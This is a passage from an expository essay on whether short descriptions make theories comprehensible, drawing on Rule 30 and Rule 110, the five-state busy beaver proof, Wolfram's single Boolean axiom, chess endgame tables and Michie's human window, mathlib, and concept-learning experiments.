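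A single column is harder to analyse. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that no column can settle on a constant value if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of 1s. If a column stayed at 1, the formula would force the column to its left to stay at 0. But a column could stay at 0 only if the cells to its left contained infinitely many 1s. Condrey's bounds also imply that a run of equal digits starting at step 1,000 of the centre column can last at most 1,002 steps. All longer periods remain open, so after forty years of study nobody has ruled out that the centre column eventually alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

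Other parts of the pattern are predictable. The diagonal along the right edge is all 1s, the next one in alternates between 0 and 1, and *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) proves that every diagonal parallel to this edge is periodic. But the $n$th digit of the centre column lies on the $n$th diagonal, where the bound on the period grows exponentially with $n$, so this gives no obvious shortcut for computing the digit. If fair coin tosses determine the starting row instead, every later cell is 1 with probability exactly one half, because its left neighbour acts as a fresh coin toss in the formula. As *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) notes, this implies nothing about the pattern from a single 1.

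*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out small finite automata as a shortcut for computing the column's digits. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The paper shows that one would need at least 8,191 states to read the binary digits of $n$ from the lowest up and output the $n$th digit of the column. An automaton with that many states or more could still exist.

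### Rule 110 can carry out any computation

From many starting rows, Rule 110 settles into a repeating background with small disturbances, called gliders, that travel across it at fixed speeds. When two gliders collide, they may pass through each other, vanish or turn into different ones. Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that gliders were enough to carry out any computation, and Matthew Cook published the proof in 2004 as *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*.

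Cook used gliders to imitate a cyclic tag system, a very simple system that can carry out any computation. It has a word made of 0s and 1s and a list of strings that it goes through in a cycle. At each step, it deletes the first digit of the word and adds the current string to the end only if that digit was 1. Then it moves to the next string. With the list 11, 01 and the starting word 1, the word becomes 11, then 101, then 0111, then 111.

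In Rule 110, a group of stationary gliders holds the word. An endless stream of gliders encoding the list arrives from the right. When part of this stream hits the word's first digit, the collision destroys the digit. If the digit was a 0, the debris also destroys the gliders for the current string. If it was a 1, those gliders pass through to the far side of the word, where a second stream from the left makes them stop and join the word. Most of the work in the proof is getting the spacing right so that every collision has the intended result.

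No algorithm can tell in general whether a computation will ever finish, so no general method can answer some questions about Rule 110 either. Esolang's *Rule 110* explains that one such question is whether a given glider will ever appear from a given starting row. People may still be able to answer it for one particular row. The result requires starting rows that repeat one pattern forever to the left and a different one forever to the right. It is not known whether Rule 110 can carry out every computation from a finite pattern on a blank row.

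Someone can know the table for Rule 110 without suspecting that the rule is universal. According to Wolfram Science's *SOME HISTORICAL NOTES*, Cook became convinced after a few months that nobody would ever prove it. He later wrote design software for arranging the rule's structures and found the main elements of the proof in 1994, with corrections as late as 1998. Yet the same notes describe the finished proof as "conceptually quite straightforward". Richard (2008) replaced Cook's long arguments about combinations of gliders with a formal language for gliders and collisions, which allowed a higher-level proof. People can therefore understand why Rule 110 is universal, but only with a lot of material that isn't in the eight-bit table.

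### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its state after $n$ steps with much less work than running all $n$ steps. Rule 30 seems to be irreducible, and Wolfram believes that irreducibility is common among simple programs.

Complexity theorists have proved that some computations are irreducible in roughly this sense. The time hierarchy theorem, from the 1960s, shows that for almost any reasonable time limit, a computer can solve some problems within the limit but not in much less time. Part of this carries over to Rule 110. Cook's version simulates other computers with an exponential slowdown, but Turlough Neary and Damien Woods reduced the slowdown to a polynomial in 2006, as Elementary CA Zoo's *Rule 110* recounts. It follows that no method can always jump to step $t$ of Rule 110 in time polynomial in the number of digits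 of $t$ and the size of the starting description, because such a method would also solve, in polynomial time, problems that the theorem shows need exponential time. This argument doesn't exclude a method that takes $\sqrt{t}$ steps, and it applies only to the hardest starting rows.

The irreducibility of Rule 30's centre column is a conjecture, and Wolfram's third prize question asks for a proof of a version of it. The evidence is that many people have looked for a shortcut without finding one, but such failures can be misleading. In the 1990s, Simon Plouffe found a way to compute the $n$th binary digit of π without computing all the earlier ones, which people had assumed was impossible. His method still takes at least on the order of $n$ steps.

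### The five-state busy beaver

A Turing machine has a head that moves along an endless tape of cells, reading and writing symbols. At each step, a table tells it what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, based on its current state and the symbol under the head. The busy beaver number $S(n)$ is the largest number of steps that a machine with $n$ states and two symbols can take from a tape of 0s before it halts. For five states, the machine with the longest run is:

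| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, right, B | write 1, left, C |
| B | write 1, right, C | write 1, right, B |
| C | write 1, right, D | write 0, left, E |
| D | write 1, left, A | write 1, left, D |
| E | halt | write 0, left, A |

There are about 16.7 trillion rule tables the size of the one for the five-state, two-symbol busy beaver, a Turing machine, so 44 bits are enough to specify one. Started on a blank tape, this machine writes four 1s in its first four steps, then goes back and erases two of them. It halts after 47,176,870 steps, a number nobody could guess from the table, although anyone can follow its rules.

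The run also has a shorter description. At certain moments the tape contains only a block of $n$ 1s, with the head just to the left of it. If $n = 3k$, the next such block has length $5k+6$; if $n = 3k+1$, it has length $5k+9$; and if $n = 3k+2$, the machine halts. Starting from 0, the lengths are 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284, and the last has remainder 2 when divided by 3. With this rule, a person can check in a few minutes that the machine halts.

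A reader who has the added rule can predict the output. Explaining why the run is so long is harder, because no one knows of any reason for the remainder 2 to come so late. If remainders behaved like rolls of a three-sided die, none of fourteen lengths in a row would leave remainder 2 about once in 300 tries.

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine in 1989, but it took until 2024 to prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online group of mostly non-academic contributors did it. The group first cut the number of machines to 181,385,789 by starting from an empty table and filling in an entry only when the machine reached it. For each one, the proof has to establish either that it halts within 47,176,870 steps or that it never halts.

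The group could easily show that a machine halts by running it. To prove that a machine never halts, they usually looked for a set of configurations (a configuration is the state, the tape and the position of the head) that includes the starting configuration, includes no halting configuration, and is such that one step from any member leads to another member. They wrote programs that found such sets automatically for large families of machines. The programs failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these, Skelet #1, runs for about $5.42 \times 10^{51}$ steps before it begins to repeat, and each repetition takes more than 8 billion steps.

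The final proof is a computer file for Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The main part has 27,274 lines, and Coq needs about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores to check it. If Coq is sound, a sceptic has to read only the 121 lines that define the terms and state the theorem. Allen Brady's 1983 proof for four states required more trust, because he examined printouts of the last remaining machines and determined "to the author's satisfaction" that none would stop. The five-state proof is easier to check than the four-state one, but it is much too long for most people to understand as a whole. Blanchard and colleagues wrote their paper partly to give people a readable version.

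### Antihydra

A machine with six states can be specified in 56 bits. One such machine, called Antihydra, also has behaviour that is short to describe. Take a number $n$, starting from 8, and a counter, starting from 0. At each step, add 2 to the counter if $n$ is even and subtract 1 if it is odd, then replace $n$ with $3n/2$, rounded down. The machine halts if the counter would go below 0.

The numbers start 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, and after these eight steps the counter is at 10. The machine can halt only if, at some point, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If the parities behaved like coin tosses, the counter would rise by half a unit per step on average, and the chance of it ever falling $a$ units below its current value would be $((\sqrt{5}-1)/2)^a$, or about $0.62^a$. The counter has already passed a billion in simulations, so on this model the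 chance that Antihydra ever halts is less than 1 in $10^{200{,}000{,}000}$.

Nobody had turned this estimate into a proof when Blanchard and colleagues wrote. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number $n$ with $3n+1$. A reader who fully understands Antihydra's rule, and can predict any step they have time to compute, still can't answer the most natural question about it, which is whether it ever halts. Blanchard and colleagues predict, with some humour, that nobody will ever prove the value of $S(6)$, since Brady had made the same prediction about $S(5)$ in 1990.

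Slightly larger machines can encode famous problems. One with 25 states, which takes about 333 bits to describe, halts only if some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes, which would disprove Goldbach's conjecture. Another, with 748 states, halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If those axioms are consistent, they can't prove that this machine runs forever.

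### A single axiom for logic

In the cases so far, the difficulty was predicting what a rule does. With the shortest axiom for Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false statements, prediction is easy and the difficulty is explanation. Wolfram found the axiom in 2000 by searching through small equations with a computer:

$$((a \cdot b) \cdot c) \cdot (a \cdot ((a \cdot c) \cdot a)) = c$$

The dot can stand for "not both", so that $a \cdot b$ is false only when $a$ and $b$ are both true. Textbooks usually start instead from eight laws about "and", "or" and "not", for example that "$a$ and $b$" means the same as "$b$ and $a$". Henry Sheffer reduced these in 1913 to three laws for the dot alone:

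$$(a \cdot a) \cdot (a \cdot a) = a$$
$$a \cdot (b \cdot (b \cdot b)) = a \cdot a$$
$$(a \cdot (b \cdot c)) \cdot (a \cdot (b \cdot c)) = ((b \cdot b) \cdot a) \cdot ((c \cdot c) \cdot a)$$

Sheffer's laws are easier to read than Wolfram's single axiom, even though they contain 17 dots and the axiom has six. Since $a \cdot a$ means "not $a$", Sheffer's first law is the rule that two negations cancel out. No one has found a similar reading of Wolfram's axiom.

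A truth table with eight rows confirms that the axiom is true of "not both". It is hard to show that every other law of Boolean algebra follows from it. In *Who Can Understand the Proof?* (2025), Wolfram examines a 307-step proof of this by a theorem-proving program. Its intermediate results contain up to 60 symbols. Each step uses one known equation to rewrite part of another, sometimes after substituting expressions for variables in both.

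A large part of the proof goes into showing that $a \cdot b = b \cdot a$, which takes 104 steps. A textbook can list the equivalent laws for "and" and "or" as axioms. If every step used only the original axiom, the proof would have 83,314 steps and include expressions with tens of thousands of symbols. Wolfram Science's *axiom systems of present day mathematics* estimates that a reader exploring the axiom's consequences at random would come across perhaps $10^{100}$ other theorems before finding the result.

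Wolfram tried to make the proof comprehensible by looking for common expressions that deserved a name, for intermediate results that recur across more than a thousand other proofs, and for interpretations of the dot that would show what each intermediate result is about. Adding two intermediate results as axioms shortened the proof of another law from 56 steps to 9, but he still found the steps "remarkably hard to follow". He concludes that the theorem may have no explanation a person could understand, and attributes this to computational irreducibility.

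That conclusion goes further than Wolfram's evidence. Irreducibility is about how the work grows with the number of steps, so it doesn't strictly apply to a single proof. The 104 steps are also only what one program found. For small results where Wolfram could find the shortest proof, the program's was often about twice as long. He does show that nobody has understood the proof in 25 years, although he has tried hard. Norman Megill, who created a well-known system for checking proofs, was also working on simplifying it shortly before he died in 2021.

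By most tests, the axiom is still comprehensible to someone who trusts the theorem. They can use a truth table to check whether an equation follows from the axiom, but they can't explain why this works. Mathematicians are now in a similar position with some much longer proofs by AI systems. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from a 166-page proof about fluid flow, even though mathematicians believed it was correct.

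### Gliders, guns and coarse descriptions

People understand a great deal about at least one small rule with very complicated behaviour. In John Conway's Game of Life, cells lie on a square grid and each has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. Like Rule 110, the game can carry out any computation, so no method answers every question about its long-term behaviour. Yet enthusiasts can predict a lot of that behaviour and have built working computers inside the game.

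People who study the Game of Life have a large vocabulary for its patterns. A glider is a group of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. A gun is a pattern that sends out gliders at regular intervals, and the first one found sends one out every 30 steps. Someone who knows these words can predict that an unobstructed glider will be 1,000 cells further along after 4,000 steps, without computing the steps. They can also design a circuit by treating a stream of gliders as a signal. Some of the vocabulary makes fine distinctions. LifeWiki's article *Matthew Cook* credits Cook, who also produced the Rule 110 proof, with work in 2000 on distinguishing two kinds of composite pattern that never change.

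Researchers have done the same for other small rules. ESCOM-IPN's *Elemental Cellular Automaton Rule 110* catalogues the rule's gliders and gives each a code. The busy beaver group sorts Turing machines into bouncers, counters, bells and helices by the shapes their histories make on a page. Blanchard and colleagues warn against taking these families too seriously, because very different behaviours can produce similar shapes.

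This is good evidence that people can come to understand the behaviour of a small rule, but not that shortness makes a theory comprehensible, since the rules of Life fit in two sentences and the useful vocabulary fills an encyclopedia. The vocabulary also works best on patterns that people designed. The R-pentomino starts with five live cells, as many as the glider has, but takes 1,103 steps to settle down, which people learned by running it.

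Another way to predict a complicated rule's behaviour is to leave out some of the detail. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for coarse descriptions of elementary automata. They grouped the cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single value, and searched for a new rule that would predict these values without the discarded details. They found such descriptions even for some rules with very complicated behaviour, including Rule 110.

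Rule 146, for example, outputs 1 for the patterns 111, 100 and 001, and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row one step earlier, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. So if we divide the row into blocks of three cells and track only which blocks are 111, a block is 111 after three steps exactly when it and both of its neighbours were 111 at the start. This rule for blocks is simple and easy to understand, because regions of 111 blocks just shrink from the edges until they are gone.

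The coarse rule discards nearly all of the information. From a random starting row, Rule 146 soon leaves almost no blocks of 111, so the coarse rule's answers are correct but mostly 0. A description that kept more of what makes a rule interesting would be more useful, but might not exist. In a longer 2006 paper, Israeli and Goldenfeld reported coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. Their search found none for the other 16, which include Rule 30.

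### Whether these cases are typical

Researchers chose these examples because they are surprising, and a busy beaver is by definition the most extreme machine of its size. The full list of five-state machines is a fairer sample. Running each of the 181 million machines for at most 130 steps, and looking for a halt or a repeating pattern, is enough to determine whether 97% of them halt. Only thirteen needed individual proofs. Most very short programs behave in ways that are easy to understand, at least when they start from a blank tape.

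Scientific theories also differ from arbitrary programs in that people have selected them. Wolfram argues that the areas mathematicians consider interesting tend to be those where they have found general abstractions that let them avoid the low-level details. Physics has probably been selected in a similar way, so physicists' ability to use their short laws is weak evidence about short theories in general.

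An AI system that ranks theories by length and fit to data would rarely select any of the 97% of machines that halt or repeat within 130 steps, because they can't reproduce rich data. The short theories that do fit such data must come from the minority with complicated behaviour. Whether people can predict that behaviour would depend on whether someone, or the system itself, also finds patterns in it that make it predictable, as gliders do in some cellular automata.

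## Longer descriptions that people can use

The rules of the Game of Life fit in two sentences, but enthusiasts can predict much of what happens in it because they have also compiled a long catalogue of patterns. For chess endgames, programmers have written descriptions of the same knowledge at several lengths, so we can compare what people can do with each.

### One endgame in four forms

Take the ending in which White has a king and a queen and Black has a king and a rook. White can win from all but a few special positions, either by checkmate or by capturing the rook first. This can take 31 moves against the best defence, and Black can claim a draw if White captures nothing for 50. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino describe four kinds of program that can play the ending:

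1. **Rules and search.** The program contains only the rules of chess and the principle that what is good for one side is bad for the other. To choose a move, it follows the possible lines of play to the end of the game.
2. **A table.** Each entry pairs one position with the best move.
3. **Rules for classes of positions.** Each rule tests a few features of the position and recommends a move.
4. **Subgames.** A chess expert splits the ending into stages, each of which ends when White reaches a position from which the rest is easier. The program uses a few simple tests to decide which stage it is in, then searches only as far as the end of that stage.

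The first program is by far the shortest. Van Emden and Vellino estimate that it would take about 10,000 bytes, or 80,000 bits, even for the whole game of chess. The table for this one ending has about 4 million entries. Rotating and reflecting the board lets one king stay within ten squares, which leaves 564 ways to place the two kings. With 62 squares for the queen, 61 for the rook and either side to move, that makes 4.3 million positions, some of them illegal. Neither side ever has more than 35 possible moves, so each entry needs 6 bits. The whole table therefore needs about 24 million bits, about 300 times as many as the program.

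Yet, like the table of best replies in Go, this one has a low Kolmogorov complexity. Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories computed it by working backwards. Such a program first marks the positions in which White has already won. It then marks any position from which White can move to a marked one, and any from which every move by Black leads to a marked one, and repeats this until it finds no more. The program also needs a fixed rule for choosing between equally good moves, because if Thompson had settled ties by tossing coins, a description of the table would have to include the result of every toss.

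The methods require very different amounts of computation. Suppose White has about 20 possible moves at each turn and Black about 10, so there are about 200 combinations of one White move and one Black move. A search 31 moves deep that never reuses its results then has to follow $200^{31}$ lines of play, or about $10^{71}$. The table takes one look-up. Subgames fall in between. A stage that lasts three moves has $200^3$, or 8 million, lines, so ten such stages have 80 million.

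### Two masters against the table

At a computing conference in Toronto in 1977, Thompson invited two International Masters, former world correspondence champion Hans Berliner and Canadian champion Lawrence Day, to play the queen's side against his table, which played the rook's. Masters can normally count on winning this ending. But neither could beat the table in many attempts, although every position they faced was winning for them, Michie and Johnston recount in *The Creative Computer* (1984).

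Chess players learn that the defender should never separate the king from the rook, because the rook needs the king's protection. The table's moves repeatedly separated them, whenever that delayed defeat for longest. Berliner and Day wanted to know the strategy behind this, but neither the program nor Thompson could give them any answer except "It's in the table."

A year later Walter Browne, a grandmaster, took up the same challenge against the chess computer Belle. According to *Pawnless chess endgame* (2019), he could have won his first game in 31 moves from the starting position. After 45 moves he realised he wouldn't win within 50, and the game was drawn. He then studied the ending and won a second game from a different position. A strong player could therefore learn from the table's play, but he had to find the useful patterns himself.

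Berliner and Day only played against the table, but reading it would have helped them little. Anyone can look up the best move in a given position at once, but the reason for that move is spread over a huge number of entries that the table doesn't group together. To learn why the rook should leave the king in some position, they would have had to look up what happens after each reply by White, then after each answer by Black, for up to thirty moves.

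### The human window

Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, argued at the Toronto session that programs need more than speed and accuracy. His *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982) lists the usual aims of machine learning as making information more accurate, more plentiful, or cheaper or faster to deliver, and adds the aim of making it intelligible to the user.

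He pictured a range of programs for the same task, all complete and correct, which differ in how much they calculate and how much they look up. The program at one end contains only the rules of chess. People can understand it and easily check that it is correct, but they can't carry it out, because they can hold only a few layers of moves and countermoves in short-term memory. (Wolfram's Rule 30 is similar, since anyone can follow a single step.) The program at the other end is the table. A publisher could print it like a telephone directory and a player could look up each position, but people can't understand it, because it doesn't include the purpose of any move.

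A programmer can add stages to the rules and still have something people understand, or group positions in the table that call for the same move and still have something people can carry out. Michie calls the overlap between these two ranges, if there is one, the human window. He thought researchers should find out whether each task has a window and, if it does, build the program inside it.

Van Emden and Vellino argue that the third and fourth forms of the queen and rook ending fall in the window, but they did not test this on players. Nobody can search a stage with 8 million lines of play by hand, so a person can use the subgames only if they can also see which few lines matter. The rules for classes of positions might test features that no chess player would recognise. A program can also fall between the two extremes and still be opaque. Many modern chess programs, for example, combine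 search with a neural network that has millions of parameters. They use a moderate amount of both calculation and memory, but no part of them corresponds to an instruction such as "drive the king to the edge of the board". Researchers have since run experiments to measure a related "cognitive window".

Van Emden and Vellino also make an economic argument for the middle of the range. Storing a few results can make a pure search much faster, and a little decoding can make a table much smaller, with diminishing returns in both cases. They conclude that the cheapest machine able to play the ending would use one of the middle forms, so introducing meaningful concepts would save money. But they concede that this requires an idealised market, because even the cheapest real computer has room for the table. Programmers who care only about cost therefore have no reason to prefer a form that people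 understand, at least for an ending this small.

### The Hoogovens rolling mill

Michie's main example outside chess was a hot-strip steel mill, where a series of rollers squeezes a slab into a thin sheet. Each set of rollers has to run faster than the one before, and a mistake can cause an expensive stoppage of the whole line. In 1975 the Dutch company Hoogovens installed a highly automated hot-strip mill at IJmuiden, and output fell.

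According to the *New Scientist* report that Michie and Johnston quote, the operators didn't fully understand the control theory behind the programs. They became so unsure of themselves that they sometimes left the control posts unmanned. At other times they stood back until something was clearly going wrong, and stepped in so late that productivity dropped below that of traditional plants. Van Emden and Vellino's retelling adds an earlier stage, in which the operators were tempted to intervene while the automatic system was working as intended.

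Michie took this to show that people can't supervise a program written only for performance. It is weak evidence, because the new design also enclosed the path of the steel, so the operators couldn't see what they were rolling. Poor visibility and poor displays might have caused much of the trouble even with a simple control program.

As with the rules of Go, how comprehensible the control system was depended on what someone wanted to know. An engineer might have read its accurate mathematical models without difficulty, but an operator needed to know whether the line was behaving normally at that moment. The consultants recommended displays that would help operators predict the mill's performance and understand the automation's decisions, instead of showing only the current state.

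### Structured induction

Michie's student Alen Shapiro tried to make machine-learned rules that fall inside the human window. He used a chess ending in which White has a king and a pawn on a7, one step from becoming a queen, and Black has a king and a rook. There are 209,718 legal positions with White to move, and the task, which international masters find difficult, is to decide whether White can force a win. In *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (1983), Shapiro explains that experts can judge particular positions much better than they can state the rules they use. He wanted a "brain-compatible" rule, one that a person could understand and could check by applying it mentally to any given case.

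Ross Quinlan's program ID3 learns rules from examples and expresses them as decision trees, where the answer to each test determines the next one. A tree for deciding whether to use an umbrella might test the weather first, and test whether you are sheltered only if it is wet. ID3 builds a tree from a small set of examples, adds some of the cases the tree gets wrong to the set, and builds a new tree, repeating this until no errors remain.

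In the pawn ending, the features Shapiro used reduced the 209,718 positions to 3,196 different combinations of values. ID3 needed only 175 examples to build a tree that classified every position correctly. Despite this compression, a tree built in one piece can be very hard to read. Chess Programming Wiki's *Alen Shapiro* describes the rules ID3 produced as "massively unwieldy and incomprehensible".

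In Shapiro's solution, structured induction, an expert splits the problem before ID3 learns anything. The expert chooses the features that matter most. If a programmer can't code one of them directly, it becomes a subproblem, which the expert splits in the same way. ID3 then learns a small tree for each subproblem, starting at the bottom, from examples that the expert supplies. Each finished tree gets a name and serves as a single test in the tree above it. The pawn ending took nine trees. One tests whether Black can delay the pawn's promotion, using the results of others that test, for instance, whether White's king is in check or whether Black threatens a double attack.

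The rule can print the tests it used. In one of Shapiro's examples, White has a king on g8 and a pawn on a7, and Black has a king on c7 and a rook on d4. The printout contains nineteen questions, each indented beneath the one it helps to answer. They include whether White can safely capture the rook (no), whether Black controls the promotion square (no), and whether there is a double attack (yes). If the pawn becomes a queen, the rook moves to d8, where it is protected by Black's king and attacks both White's king and the new queen, so the rule classifies the position as not won. Shapiro thought the printout could be improved, because the answer to the main question comes last, and he suggested ways to reorder the text.

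Shapiro and his experts built the rule from 325 examples. A complete table of the ending later showed that the rule was wrong about 15 of the 209,718 positions. With the printouts, correcting these errors took two hours, whereas similarly subtle errors had previously taken about twenty times as long. The comparison also revealed a mistake in the table, which counted a stalemate as a win for White. A question-and-answer trail makes such disagreements much easier to settle because a person can see which test went wrong.

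Structured induction made the description readable by dividing it into small parts with familiar names, not by making it longer. Shapiro reports that it compressed the endgame further than ID3 did alone, much as the helper for "parent" shortened the great-grandparent program. It is less clear how much this would help other people, because the experts who approved the trees had also chosen the parts and supplied the examples.

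### Near-decomposability

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave a general account of when such splitting works. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. In the short run each part behaves almost independently, and in the long run its behavior depends on the other parts only through their overall state.

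His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the differences within each room disappear in hours, while those between rooms last for days. Someone predicting a room's temperature needs to know the average temperature of the other rooms, but not the temperature of each cubicle in them.

Ten rooms of 100 cubicles contain 1,000 cubicles, which form 499,500 pairs. If any two cubicles might affect each other, a full description has to cover every pair. In a nearly decomposable building, a person studying one room needs only its 4,950 internal pairs and an average for each of the other nine rooms. A description of the whole building needs ten sets of 4,950 pairs and 45 links between rooms, or 49,545 items, about a tenth of the 499,500 pairs.

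Simon's account supports a link between shortness and comprehensibility, because leaving out negligible interactions makes a description both shorter and easier to use. He suspected that complex systems that can't be simplified this way might largely escape our understanding. But further compression can make a description harder to use. A program can save more space by compressing files together than by compressing each separately, because it can use similarities between them, but the computer may then have to unpack many files to open one. Compressing a theory in the same way would remove the boundaries that let a reader study one part alone.

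Some subjects also have no good boundaries. In the queen and rook ending, moving either king by one square can change the best move for the queen, so nobody can divide the board into regions and study each separately. The useful divisions are between stages of the game, and it took chess experts to find them.

### A library of 210,000 theorems

Mathlib is a library of mathematics for Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. In May 2025 it contained over 210,000 theorems and 100,000 definitions, and volunteers have kept adding to it. Very few users have read more than a small part of it, and they don't need to read the rest to use it.

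Someone who needs to know that the square root of 2 is irrational can search mathlib and find a theorem called `irrational_sqrt_two`. Its statement takes one line. The proof is also very short, because it uses a more general theorem about the square roots of prime numbers. That theorem depends on the definitions of a square root and of the real numbers, which mathlib constructs from sequences of fractions. The user can stop reading at the statement, because Lean has checked the proof and everything it depends on. Theorem names are also consistent. The theorem that addition is commutative is called `add_comm`, and the one for multiplication is called `mul_comm`, so a user can often guess a theorem's name before finding it.

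A library this size still has reasons to be brief, though brevity sometimes makes it harder for beginners. Students learn separate definitions for the limit of a sequence, the limit of a function at a point, limits from the left and right, and so on. If there were eight kinds, the theorem about composing two limits would need $8 \times 8 \times 8 = 512$ versions. Mathlib instead covers them all with one abstract notion, called a filter, so one theorem replaces hundreds and an expert has much less to search through. But a student who knows only the textbook definitions has to learn about filters before they can read the theorems about limits.

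Lean also doesn't check whether a reader interprets the statement correctly. Division in mathlib always gives an answer, so the library defines $1/0$ as 0. This makes many theorems simpler to state, and it causes no contradiction, because the theorems that would fail for zero explicitly exclude it. But someone who doesn't know the convention can misread a correct theorem. Lean doesn't check comments or file locations either, so volunteers have to review whether a comment describes a definition accurately and whether a file is in the folder where people would look for it.

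### Finding one statement among a million

Good organisation can make a statement in a long theory much faster to find. Suppose a theory contains a million statements. An editor groups them in tens and gives each group a heading, then groups the headings in tens, and continues until there are ten headings at the top. Since $10^6$ is a million, a reader goes through six levels to reach any statement. They read ten headings at each level (at the last level, the statements' titles), or 60 in total, which takes five minutes at five seconds each. Reading all million statements at the same speed would take about 58 days without sleep.

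This adds $10 + 100 + 1{,}000 + 10{,}000 + 100{,}000 = 111{,}110$ group headings, so if each is as long as a statement, the text grows by 11%. A length-based prior would penalise the organised version for that extra length, even though a reader with a specific question is far better off with it. With two headings at each level, the reader would go through about 20 levels and read only 40 headings, but would have more chances to go wrong. A reader who makes each choice correctly 95% of the time would reach the right statement in 74% of cases with six choices, but in only 36% with twenty.

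The reader saves this time only if the question touches few parts of the theory. An answer that depends on ten scattered statements requires reading at most 600 headings. But if each statement relies on three others, following these references five levels down from one statement adds up to $3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363$ more statements to read. The reader can skip these only where they can trust a summary of them, as a mathlib user trusts a theorem that Lean has checked. Some questions can't be answered from a small part of the theory. For example, confirming that no two of the million statements conflict would require comparing about 500 billion pairs, unless the theory's structure ruled most of them out.

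Bad headings can also do harm. If an exception to a rule is under a heading where nobody would expect it, a reader can find the rule in five minutes and leave with a wrong answer. They would have found the exception if they had read everything.

### Long works that few people can survey

Dividing a proof into parts can do little to help people understand it if the proof is as long as the longest ones by computers. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a question about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 for which $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$. They proved that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two sets so that neither contains a complete triple, but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. The proof is about 200 terabytes long. Someone reading day and night at the rate Suzuki and Wang give, 4 billion bits a year, would need 400,000 years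 to read it.

A computer can check this proof, and its Kolmogorov complexity is low because a program of ordinary length generated it. The proof is also organised, since the three researchers split the problem into about a million cases. But the description of each case only lists which numbers go in which set. Someone could look up a case and see how it fails, and still not know why the limit is 7,825.

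People wrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and its parts have meaningful names. Finite simple groups are the basic components of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Mathematicians in many fields rely on this list and can do so without knowing the proof that it is complete. That proof runs to more than 10,000 pages in several hundred papers by about 100 authors, and only a few specialists have ever had a good grasp of the whole.

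Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in 1983 that the proof was finished. But the part on quasithin groups depended on an incomplete, unpublished manuscript of about 800 pages by Geoffrey Mason. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a new proof of about 1,200 pages. Specialists could read individual papers, but someone had to account for every part to know whether the proof was complete. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began publishing a shorter and better organised version in 1994, partly so that the knowledge would outlast the people who had it. By 2023 the new version had reached its tenth volume and was still unfinished.

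## Experiments in which shorter patterns are easier to learn

Psychologists have run controlled experiments on patterns far smaller than a proof or a chess endgame. They give dozens of people the same patterns and compare the mistakes made on each pattern with the length of its shortest description. In several of these experiments, people found patterns harder when their shortest descriptions were longer, and in one the correlation between mistakes and description length was almost perfect.

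### Rules about amoebas

In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published a classic study of how people learn simple rules. It used eight objects that differed in three two-valued features, such as colour, size and shape. Each concept picked out four of the objects. There are 70 such concepts, which fall into six types if we ignore which feature plays which part. People found type I easiest to learn, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally type VI.

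For decades nobody had a simple explanation for this order. Feldman (2000) proposed in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* that it follows the length of the shortest formula that describes each concept using only "and", "or" and "not". He measured length as the total number of times features appear in the formula.

Suppose the objects are amoebas whose nuclei are dark or light, large or small, and round or angular. One type I concept consists of the four amoebas with light nuclei. Describing them one at a time takes twelve mentions, three for each amoeba, but "not dark" covers all four with one. A type VI concept might consist of the amoebas whose nuclei are light, small and angular; light, large and round; dark, small and round; or dark, large and angular. If $a$ stands for dark, $b$ for large and $c$ for round, its shortest formula is

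$$(a \land ((\lnot b \land c) \lor (b \land \lnot c))) \lor (\lnot a \land ((\lnot b \land \lnot c) \lor (b \land c)))$$

This has ten mentions, so it is only two mentions shorter. It means that a dark nucleus must be large or round but not both, while a light one must be both or neither.

Feldman tested 41 types of concept on 215 people, covering every concept with three or four features and two to four members. Participants saw all the amoebas on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds, with the members of a "species" in the top half. They then saw the amoebas one at a time, in random order, and pressed a button to say whether each belonged. Feldman also tested every type except the six original ones with the labels swapped, so that the larger group counted as the species, for a total of 76 cases.

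People made more errors when the formula was longer and when the larger group counted as the species. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in accuracy. In a later review, *The acquisition of Boolean concepts*, Goodwin and Johnson-Laird (2013) attribute almost 20% of the variation to which group counted as the species, which leaves roughly 30% for length. Length therefore has a substantial effect, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

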